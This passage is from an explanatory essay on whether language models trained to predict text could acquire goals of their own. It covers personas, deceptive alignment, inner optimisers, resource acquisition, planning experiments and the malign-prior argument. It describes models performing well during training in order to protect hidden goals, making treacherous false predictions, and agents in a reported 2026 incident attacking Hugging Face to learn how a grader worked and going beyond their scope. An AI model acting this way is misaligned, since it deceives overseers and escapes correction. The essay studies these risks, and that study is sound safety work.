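Other experiments support the idea that descriptions alone can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4 continue a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". It continued with making paperclips,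 the standard goal of runaway AI in thought experiments. This suggests that when a prompt requires a goal, a model may take one from familiar writing about AI. It doesn't show that the model had a secret goal of its own.

Besides stories about AI, the ordinary human ambition and loyalty in a training corpus may also cause trouble. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitating human drives could explain misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as an AI breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. They do not test this explanation. Bengio proposes marking training data to separate what people claim or want from what is true.

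### Does reinforcement learning select a character or build an agent?

One view is that reinforcement learning only determines which character the model predicts. Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger who brought Janus's essay to a wider audience, takes this view in *Janus' simulators*. He describes models trained on human ratings as simulators that have been made to play a helpful assistant. The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning produces an agent whose behaviour no longer comes from predicting anyone.

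A piece of mathematics supports the first view in an ideal case. Developers often reward a model for good outputs while penalising it for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that this amounts to Bayesian updating, with the base model as the starting belief. If r(x) is the reward for output x, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable model satisfies

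new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(r(x)/β).

In an invented example, a base model continues a question with a helpful answer 20% of the time, a rude reply 30% of the time and another question 50% of the time, and only the helpful answer earns a reward, of 1. The reward acts as evidence about which kind of text this is. It raises the chance of a helpful answer to about 40% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.2, while the rude reply and the extra question keep their ratio of three to five.

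The same formula shows why conditioning by reward can go wrong. Suppose the base model assigns a sincere helper four times the probability of an AI that only pretends to be helpful, and both would give identical answers to every question the developers grade. The ratio stays at four to one however large the reward is, because both earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that many different characters are consistent with a high reward, and that developers may not know which one they are getting.

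Real training departs from the ideal case. Hubinger and colleagues note that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one highly rewarded kind of answer and stop producing others that are just as good. Under the formula, equally rewarded answers would keep their relative frequencies. Some developers also stop training early instead of using the explicit penalty, which the proof does not cover.

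Marks and colleagues find some support for selection in how models generalise. When researchers train a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it may also start to produce statements about wanting to harm people. This makes sense if training has made a malicious character more likely, since malicious people do both. If the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code, the broader malice doesn't appear, presumably because writing flawed code on request is weak evidence about a person's character. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this kind of malice and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original corpus.

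There is also evidence that training adds something beyond faithful prediction of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will flip a coin, then pose a harmless dice problem if it lands heads or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The trained model was completing the user's words, and the Assistant's character has no effect on the user's coin, so even a faithful prediction of a kind-hearted Assistant should have made heads and tails about equally likely.

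This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning only conditions a predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite explanations. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own preferences and the Assistant is a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant's preferences have leaked into other text. They also found that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file. If the network were an agent with steady goals of its own, we would expect to see signs of them more often in text without chat formatting.

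A possibility between these views is that training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and as Bob on the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive its users, and studying each character's honesty would not reveal this.

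How far selection can explain an assistant depends partly on how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can create skill without any characters to select from, since networks that started from random parameters have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human games to copy. The evidence for language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to get better at difficult chess puzzles by acquiring new ability. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the trained model, though a few new features could still matter a lot.

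The persona view can also explain away a lot of contrary evidence. Marks and colleagues attribute human-like behaviour to the character, and many strange errors to the network playing the character badly. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make it hard to say in advance what would refute the view.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is consistent with both training by reward and imitation of people. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how an automatic grader worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by a shortcut. The grader did not check for shortcuts. Training that rewards passing tests might produce this attention to grading. But one agent also reasoned that the action was outside its intended scope and went ahead with the words "Peers doing it. We should continue." People have often written excuses like that,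 and a predictor could have learned it from them.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning will give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not notice their account becoming less useful, but they call this an impression and not a measurement.

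## Whether training for prediction could produce a system with its own goal

A goal of the model's own would persist from one prompt to the next, whatever text the model was predicting, whereas the goals of characters in a predicted text disappear when the text ends. Such a goal could arise without anyone intending it, because developers do not choose the mechanism that training produces, and that mechanism might contain an inner optimiser.

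Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the argument for taking this seriously. They wrote mostly about reinforcement learning. Applied to a pure predictor, the argument has four premises:

1. To predict hard data well, a model has to search internally, for example through possible chess moves or steps of a proof.
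2. A search process that arises in training can have an objective that differs from the training objective.
3. Some of these objectives make good predictions useful only as a means to something else.
4. Training cannot distinguish a model with such an objective from the intended predictor, because both make the same predictions.

If all four are true, training for prediction could produce a model that predicts well only as long as doing so serves some other goal. The argument does not include an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

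### Learned search and its objective

The 2019 paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Many tasks do not need this kind of search. For example, a few fixed rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess has too many positions for fixed rules, and the best programs of the time used a search procedure that programmers had written by hand.

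The paper includes a simple model of when training would favour learned search. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can do, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations the system faces, and x the amount of selection the system does for itself when it meets one of them. If building a system that can do this costs f(x), then each situation receives a total of

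(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure takes 500 of them but adds 50 bits in each situation. With 5 situations, training does better without search, because each situation then gets 200 bits instead of 150. With 100 situations, training does better with search, because each situation gets 55 bits instead of 10.

A text corpus contains far more than a hundred situations, which would favour search if each situation needed a completely different policy, as in the model. But text is repetitive, and a rule of grammar learned from one page helps on millions of others. A language model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which leaves little room for a long search, though it can partly escape this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Hubinger and colleagues expected limits on running time to favour ready-made heuristics.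 So the first premise is plausible for some data, such as hard proofs, but much of a corpus may be predictable without search.

The second premise is that a learned search could have the wrong objective. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger illustrates this with a system trained to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. Developers then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The system might still head for the exit, or it might skilfully find its way to the arrow. Its behaviour in the small mazes would have been the same either way.

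This kind of mistake is less likely to persist in a predictor than in a maze-solver. If a predictor's search looked for grammatical text instead of probable text, it would predict every ungrammatical sentence in the corpus badly, and training would correct it. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect further training to eliminate such substitutes. But training would not eliminate an objective that led to the same predictions as searching for probable text throughout the corpus.

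The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the idea of an inner objective more fundamentally. It argues that networks are unlikely to have a goal stored separately from a general mechanism for achieving goals, because specialised networks are easier to learn. On this view, a model acquires many habits that depend on context, some of which people describe as goals.

The essay adds that a system with an explicit inner objective might still not pursue it competently. For example, hospital software might ask a language model for many surgical plans, estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered more and more plans, it would eventually find one that fooled the estimator, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's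 managers to prevent lawsuits.

This shows that an objective inside a system doesn't guarantee a coherent goal in its behaviour, though the two often go together in people. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they plan effectively for other things, including having no children. The 2019 paper uses this analogy, but it also says that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

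### Predicting well for another reason

The third premise depends on a strategy that the 2019 paper explains with a robot on a small grid. The designers want the robot to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will make five trips, and the designers can change its goal only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, they change its goal, and it never goes to B again. If it goes to A on the first two trips, they leave its goal alone, and it can go to B on the last three. A robot that knew this would go to A twice, and its designers would think they had succeeded.

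Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The system must have a goal that concerns what happens after its next parameter update. It must know that training selects it by some standard, and roughly what that standard is. It must also expect this selection to end or to be escapable. For example, a predictor whose goal was a world with many paperclips might predict its corpus accurately so that training left that goal intact.

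The first condition is the hardest for a base model to meet. The 2019 paper suggests that concern for the distant future is most likely to arise when the training task requires it, for instance because actions have lasting consequences. Predicting a fixed corpus doesn't require it, so concern for later rounds wouldn't improve a model's performance in training.

Such concern could also develop from a model's ability to represent planning. People plan years ahead, and a good predictor of their writing needs some way to represent those plans. The 2023 paper warns that training could repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs, and that this is especially likely once developers add reinforcement learning. For a base model, the third premise could be true, but nobody has identified a pressure in corpus training that would make it so.

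The fourth premise is true if it means only that two models with identical predictions receive identical losses. But equal losses do not make the two models equally likely to arise. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the example of an image classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. It could learn to distinguish them by colour or by shape, and both rules fit the training data perfectly. But when the experimenters swap the colours, they find that the classifier has always learned colour, so training is biased towards that rule.

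Some writers have tried to estimate the odds by counting the goals that would lead a model to perform well in training. In a report on scheming AIs, Joe Carlsmith observed that a very wide range of long-term goals would do this, whereas a model with no hidden agenda needs a fairly specific goal. Other things being equal, this seems to make hidden agendas more likely.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would prove that networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong about nearly all the other pairs, but the network learned to add pairs it hadn't seen. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly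 but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

The reply defeats the bare counting argument, because training clearly doesn't choose at random among all the networks that fit the data. But it is less reassuring about deception than the essay suggests. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on new data of the same type, while a deceptive predictor would succeed. So we can't use a network's success on new data to determine whether it is deceptive.

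However, deception might increase a model's loss. A deceptive model that has to work out at every token why it should predict well has less computation left for the prediction. If this made its predictions noticeably worse, training would favour the honest model. The size of this effect is unknown, and it might be small if the model could work out the reason once and then predict well without repeating the reasoning.

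### Five mechanisms with the same training record

In the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues compare five mechanisms that a very capable predictor might use. They exclude simpler ones, such as a loose collection of heuristics, because they think predicting people very well requires some optimisation. They describe each remaining mechanism by its "camera", the process in the world that it tracks, and by how it turns what the camera shows into an output.

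The table applies the five descriptions to an invented case in which a waterworks uses such a model to continue its maintenance log and engineers act on the predicted entries.

| Mechanism | What it tracks | What it predicts for the log |
|---|---|---|
| Minimiser of its own loss | What the training data would contain | The entry it would expect if this log were part of the training data |
| Maximiser of long-run accuracy | All the prompts it will receive over a long period | Usually the likeliest entry, but a wrong one if this makes later entries easier to predict |
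| Deceptive agent | Progress towards its own goal, such as the number of paperclips | The likeliest entry, until a false one would serve its goal better |
| General inductor | Every process that might be producing its data | A mixture of the entries these processes would produce, weighted by their probability |
| World model with a fixed physical camera | One physical process, such as publication on certain websites | The entry that this process would most likely record |

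Once training is over, the log no longer belongs to a training set, so the loss minimiser has to treat each prompt as if training were still going on. This makes no visible difference for an ordinary log. But if the log is dated 2030 and the model has learned that its training data ended in 2022, it may treat the log as fictional, since only a fictional or misdated log could have been in the data.

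The long-run maximiser might predict a reading that leads the engineers to run every pump at one constant speed. That prediction could be wrong, but the steady pumps would make thousands of later entries easy to predict. The deceptive agent is more dangerous because its goal may have nothing to do with logs. It might give accurate predictions for years and then give a false one when nobody could correct the results in time.

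The general inductor has no hidden aim, but its hypotheses include every computable explanation of its data, even strange ones in which someone is simulating the waterworks. Hubinger and colleagues hope for the world model with a fixed camera. It would still reproduce errors, because a broken sensor's false readings also go into the log.

Engineers at the waterworks could expose some of these differences by checking the system's answers against the gauges. Checking would help less with the questions for which Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictors, such as what a group of researchers would write in a world without AI. Nobody can check that answer against the facts, because that world doesn't exist. Hubinger and colleagues suggest at least checking whether predicted events unfold realistically, but they prefer to prevent deceptive models from arising at all.

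### Is prediction an easy objective to learn?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is the easiest objective to instil of the potentially safe and useful ones they know. They consider two ways training might lead to deception.

On one account, the outcome depends on the order in which a model learns things. The model first acquires rough goals that only partly match the training objective. If it understands that objective before its goals fully match it, it can start performing well in training as a means to the goals it already has. On the other account, training ends up at the simplest mechanism that fits the data, regardless of the order of learning. That mechanism can be a deceptive agent, because such an agent can have a very simple goal and work out at run time what its trainers want.

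Both accounts require the intended objective to be complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated because even someone who knew every physical fact about the world would need a long description to specify which facts make up human preferences. Almost all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive agent must also do well. Given a good model, the instruction to minimise log loss adds very little complexity. An honest predictor may therefore be about as simple as a deceptive agent with the simplest possible goal.

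The authors then point out a weakness in their own case, which is that a predictor also has to specify its camera. Suppose developers collected web pages between 2015 and 2022. A prompt might describe a page from 2030, from a site the developers never visited, or from a world where no people are left to collect anything. Many rules for extending the collection process to such cases fit the data, and the predictor must contain enough information to pick one. A deceptive agent doesn't need such a rule, because it can work out at run time which answers best serve its goal.

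However, a deceptive agent also needs its own camera, because an agent that wants paperclips has to be able to tell how many there are in any situation. The comparison therefore depends on whether the data collection or the simplest long-term goal takes longer to describe.

A small difference in length could strongly affect which mechanism training produces. If training favoured mechanisms in proportion to 2 to the power of minus their length in bits, a mechanism ten bits shorter would be about a thousand times as likely. No known method can measure these lengths in a real network to anywhere near ten bits. The argument is therefore a reason to be more hopeful about prediction than about other objectives, but we can't derive a probability from it.

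Another objection is that leaving out the rule for the camera may not make the deceptive agent any simpler. To predict the corpus well, the agent must be able to work out what the developers collected, so its model of the world must contain this information or a way to find it. An honest predictor could use the same information and would need only a short pointer to it. The remaining question is how much complexity the pointer adds.

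*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects to the appeal to simplicity itself. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a network to learn. The essay adds that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a deceptive agent would have to behave very differently after a subtle sign that it was free to act. This would count against deception, although the essay doesn't measure how large the effect is in language models.

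If the complexity of the data-collection process (the "camera") is the problem, Hubinger and colleagues suggest making that process as simple as possible, so that an accurate description of it is short. A complete copy of a few named sources would be easier to describe than pages filtered several times. This conflicts somewhat with the hope of filtering AI-written text out of the corpus.

They give another reason for hope. Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it, and this knowledge hardly helps a model predict most text. A model might therefore become quite capable before acquiring it. The model would eventually acquire it, though, because it helps predict how developers choose their data, what papers about AI report, and what the model itself has written if its outputs appear in the corpus.

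Models that have gone through further training have known such facts about themselves for some time. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about things like its architecture and training. But to deceive, a model would have to use this knowledge unprompted when choosing an output, which is a different ability from answering questions about itself.

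### Would an accuracy goal favour acquiring resources?

An inner optimiser could be dangerous even if its objective were accuracy. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, since resources help achieve most goals. A system whose goal was to make its future predictions as accurate as possible would benefit from more computers, sensors and electricity. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In the extreme case, it would turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions.

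Hubinger and colleagues argue that a myopic predictor, which cares only about its current prediction, would not try to acquire more computing power, since a supercomputer built next year can't improve a prediction made today. This argument holds only if the predictor really is myopic and makes each prediction quickly. Suppose a company gives a system a week and internet access to produce a single forecast. Even a myopic system could spend the first six days acquiring computers to improve that forecast. A base model that returns probabilities for the next token has no such opportunity.

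The 2023 paper identifies a related problem inside the model. A capable predictor has to allocate its own limited computation, for example by spending more on a difficult sentence. It might fail to distinguish computation inside itself from computation in the rest of the world, and start treating the world as another resource to manage. Hubinger and colleagues hope that models will more naturally learn to make this distinction than to miss it, but they doubt that anyone could check this from behaviour alone without misleading the model about its situation.

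A predictor could also search for a program that solves part of a problem, and the program it finds and runs could have its own goal. The predictor would have no goal that favoured such a program, but no reason to avoid it either. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making models solve hard problems in many small written steps, so that no single step is powerful enough for such a search to happen unobserved.

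### How far ahead language models compute

Experiments cannot yet settle whether a very capable predictor would care about the future, but they can show whether existing models prepare for later tokens. Models could do this in two ways without any concern for the world. A model might compute something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the current one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. Or whatever helps with the current token may also happen to help with later ones, which the paper calls leaving breadcrumbs.

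Ordinary training permits pre-caching because a language model can use the results of its computations at earlier tokens. When it predicts the fiftieth token badly, training adjusts the computations at that position and at the previous forty-nine. Wu and colleagues trained some models this way and others with a method they called myopic training, which adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there.

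The researchers first built an artificial task that small models could hardly do without pre-caching. The model received a random number at each position, and at some positions it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and return the sum. A two-layer network can do this easily if it computes the function as each number arrives and adds the results later. When 30% of positions required a sum, the ordinary model reached an error of 0.003. The myopic model reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Inside the ordinary model, the researchers found the function's value for each number at the position where that number arrived, before it was needed.

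With real text, the difference was much smaller. The experiment used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The log loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a model given only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the improvement that came from having earlier text. Preparing for later tokens also did little to worsen the ordinary model's immediate predictions. When a new model could use the ordinary model's earlier computations and devote its own entirely to the current token, the loss fell only to 3.26.

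In a second experiment, on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest. They started from checkpoints that others had trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning pre-caching during a short period of further training. Even the largest model is small by today's standards, and the trend is a reason to repeat the test on bigger ones.

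*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple readout on the internal state of Gemma 2, a Google model, to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The readout relied less on features from pre-caching than on features directly useful for the next token. Being able to read a later word from a model's internal state therefore does not show that the model prepared it for later use.

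The training task also affects how much information a model computes about later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on sequences from artificial grammars with models trained to find paths. The computation before an answer mostly concerned the next few tokens in the grammar models, but held comparatively more information about later tokens in the path-finding models, even when training rewarded only next-token prediction. This makes sense, because a good first step depends on where the path leads.

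Researchers have also observed planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's assistants. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own choosing, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

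This is better evidence of planning than a successful readout, because changing the planned word changed the words that came before it. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further as an assistant, so we can't tell from this result how much of the planning came from training for prediction alone.

### From planning a line to having a goal

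A model can plan this way and still make myopic predictions. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can predict every word of the line better. It would stop being myopic if it overestimated a word's probability because that word would make the rest of the poem easier to predict. In corpus training, this bias would only raise the loss. Researchers could look for it by checking whether a base model systematically overestimates the probability of words that have predictable continuations.

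Ngo and colleagues give a definition that helps distinguish planning a sentence from having a goal about the world. They say a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it represents outcomes in its environment that it could influence, predicts which actions would lead to which outcomes, and consistently chooses actions it expects to lead to outcomes it favours. They leave open whether prediction training alone could produce such a system, partly because language models learn to imitate people who have goals.

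The rhyming model partly fits this definition if we treat the poem as its environment. It represents a possible last word and chooses earlier words that lead to it. But its preference for that word lasts for only one line and comes from the line before. Given a first line that ends in "light", the model has no tendency to steer the poem toward rabbits. The experiment also provides no evidence that the model chose the word for its effect on a reader.

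A model that steered poems, emails and weather reports towards whatever made people keep it running would fit the definition, with the world as its environment. To detect this, researchers could adapt Kenton and colleagues' test by varying the information the model has about the effects of its text, while keeping the text's likely continuation the same, and checking whether the model's probabilities change.

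## Whether a predictor could be misled by hypotheses about who produces its data

A predictor with no goal still needs some idea of what produces its data. Someone who has followed a thermometer's hourly log for a year expects tomorrow's entries to depend on the weather, but would predict differently if they learned that a neighbour had been typing in the numbers. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ideal predictor would give a lot of weight to hypotheses in which someone is choosing its data, and that this would let those people influence its forecasts. The argument concerns a mathematical ideal that nobody can build, and researchers disagree about whether it holds even for that ideal.

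### Predicting with every possible program

The theoretical ideal for prediction is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints data. It starts with every possible program, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and discards those that contradict the data so far. It then predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

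Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 18 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the longer one, so the chance that the next bit is 0 is 256/257, or about 99.6%.

If some program of 1,000 bits predicts the data well, the method's total log loss will never exceed that program's by more than about 1,000 bits, however long the data continue. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and a program's length depends on the programming language. The method also ignores running time, so a program that simulates a universe for a trillion years gets the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once.

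This can make the shortest program a strange one. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command that runs it. If this version had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them. Christiano worries that the shortest program that reproduces our data might similarly do so by simulating somebody else's universe.

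### How simulators could influence a forecast

The argument begins with the claim that some short programs contain intelligent beings. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can be written in only a few bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and a way to read data out of the grid. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind.

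Beings who discovered that their physics was this simple could infer that anyone using Solomonoff induction gives weight to their universe. They could then work out the simplest ways to read data from it, such as checking one cell at regular intervals, and take control of the cells being read.

Beings elsewhere who wanted to influence our world through a predictor would also need a forecast worth changing. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible target. People give a predictor data from a sensor and ask what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year about, say, how to stop an epidemic. They get the predicted answer immediately and act on it. The beings could simulate our world, reproduce the sensor data exactly, and change only the answer.

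Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to a false answer need not be longer than one that never switches, because it doesn't have to contain the switch. It only has to run the simulators' universe, and the simulators themselves decide when to interfere.

The last step is that their hypothesis outweighs the ordinary one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that assumes both universes have the same physics:

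ordinary length = physics + our starting conditions + location of our sensor

simulated length = physics + their starting conditions + location of the simulation

Specifying the location of our sensor takes many bits, because a program could read data from any star or dust cloud in the universe. The simulators need not specify all of this information, since they care only about places where somebody is making a decision. Xu adds that they can concentrate on predictors whose programming language gives the simulators' universe a short description. He guesses that this increases their weight by a factor of a million to a billion, and that concentrating on important decisions multiplies it by another thousand. Together, these factors are equivalent to shortening the simulators' program by 30 to 40 bits.

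For example, suppose each program needs 500 bits for the physics and starting conditions, and the ordinary one needs another 300 to locate the sensor. If the simulators' program needs only 260 for its location, it has about a trillion times the weight of the ordinary one. If it needs 340, the ordinary program outweighs it by the same factor. Nobody can calculate these lengths for real universes, so the argument shows how simulators could dominate the forecast but doesn't establish that they would.

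### Would the simulators' hypothesis have more weight?

Michael Cohen doubts that the simulators could find the right cells to control. In the discussion under his post *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), he points out that nothing inside a universe shows its inhabitants how the program reads out its data. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, so the inhabitants would have one chance in 3⁸⁰ of guessing them all correctly. This would mean a penalty of about 127 bits for their hypothesis.

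Christiano replies that the beings don't need to guess every way of reading out data. They could write the same message in many places, such as the most energetic events in their universe and huge arrangements of matter. Most ways of reading out data would miss all of these, but he thinks even fewer would happen to read one particular camera on Earth. This is a fair reply, because the ordinary hypothesis also has to specify its location. But neither man has estimated the fractions they are comparing. Cohen's doubt also affects motive, since beings who thought success this unlikely might not try. Christiano answers that they could try with a probability of 1%, and the penalty to their hypothesis would be only about 7 bits.

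Competition might also weaken the simulators, because a hundred civilisations that wanted a hundred different answers to the epidemic question might cancel out one another's efforts. Xu suggests that each could interfere 1% of the time, or that the simplest universe might have most of the weight anyway. Christiano expects them to bargain. Wyeth is less sure, because civilisations in separate universes may find it hard to reason about one another. A reviewer of Xu's essay complains that nobody has estimated how many such civilisations there are for each decision worth influencing.

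The objection from limited computation is more damaging to the original argument. The speed prior, an alternative to Solomonoff induction, penalizes programs for running time as well as length. If each doubling of the running time subtracts one bit, a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps loses 100 bits, more than twice what the simulators would gain under Xu's guesses. Their program would be slow because they need time to evolve, learn their physics and simulate other worlds. However, a detailed simulation of our own universe is also very slow, so a strict time limit would rule out the true hypothesis too and leave only approximations. Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can still contain a wasteful one, because finding an efficient program may take longer than running an inefficient one that is easy to find.

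The comments on *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) discuss whether simulators could understand a predictor with far more computing power than they have. One commenter replies that a problem usually has many solutions that differ greatly in efficiency, so the simulators might predict the predictor's answers without copying its method.

Wyeth originally objected that if an ideal predictor concluded that it was probably in a simulation, we should believe it too. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, it is a remarkable coincidence that the predictor's data come from a sensor attached to a decision-making computer and not from the inside of a star. Simulators who care about decisions would explain the coincidence. Anyone who knows that predictors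 are physical machines would expect the data to come from such a sensor, and so doesn't need simulators to explain it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the problem therefore extends beyond Solomonoff induction to any sufficiently powerful predictor that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. She proposes using hypotheses about the physical world instead, which would remove the simulators' advantage in explaining why the predictor is where it is. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

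### What a single false prediction could do

The guarantee about total loss seems to protect the predictor. If the simulators' program gives a false answer, the next data contradict it and the predictor discards the program. In another review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argues that with enough data, simulators can't keep any influence unless they predict as well as the best ordinary program.

But the guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, not the harm each one does. In the sealed-room case, a false answer about the epidemic could shape policy for a year before the person came out with the real answer. If no one ever entered the room, no data would ever contradict the false answer. Christiano notes that simulators could choose to lie only about important decisions for which the predictor gets no such feedback.

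Wentworth adds that the guarantee covers only worlds that a program can reproduce, which excludes any world that depends on the output of Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute that output. He concludes that the problem arises only where this kind of predictor already fails for other reasons, such as its influence on the world, and he expects that fixing those failures would also fix the problem. Christiano doubts this, since simulators could still exploit missing feedback.

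A hypothesis might predict accurately until it can cause irreversible harm, then make a treacherous prediction. If that prediction turns out false, the hypothesis loses weight, but perhaps too late to prevent the harm. Kosoy has pointed out that if the prediction makes itself come true, the hypothesis could gain weight instead.

A simulators' hypothesis can gain weight from an outcome that it helped cause by influencing the forecast. The bank that fails 95% of the time after an alarming forecast is an example. Suppose a predictor gives 60% of its weight to a simulators' hypothesis on which the bank is certain to fail, and 40% to an ordinary hypothesis that puts the chance at 30%. It announces a 72% chance of failure (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3), and depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the bank then fails, the weight of the simulators' hypothesis rises to about 83% (0.6/0.72). If depositors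 had ignored the forecast and the bank had survived, the weight would have fallen to zero.

### Anthropic capture in language models

Neural networks differ a lot from Solomonoff induction. Training doesn't weigh every program by its length, and a language model does too little computation per token to simulate a universe. A belief in simulators that changed no prediction on the corpus wouldn't reduce the loss, so training wouldn't directly reinforce it.

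These differences don't rule the problem out. Kosoy notes that a predictor could reason about what simulators would do without simulating them, as people do when they discuss the idea. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network also relies on a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalise in ways people don't endorse. But he concedes in the discussion of Xu's essay that the problem with Solomonoff induction is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It requires a predictor much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, which developers should avoid anyway. Wyeth also guesses that the ideal predictor is probably not malign "in practice".

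In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of this problem for language models, which they call anthropic capture. A predictor that believes its training data come from a simulation might predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the simulated world. It could hold this belief from the start, for example because it expects a future malign AI to run many simulations of it. A user could also cause the belief by conditioning the predictor on something very unlikely.

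One of their examples is a lucky result from a true random number generator. Suppose a predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a simulation whose operators would make the generator produce the number in the prompt. If the number has 10 random bits, it would come up by chance about once in a thousand tries, and the probability of a simulation rises to only 0.1%. With 20 bits it rises to about 51%, and with 30 bits to 99.9%.

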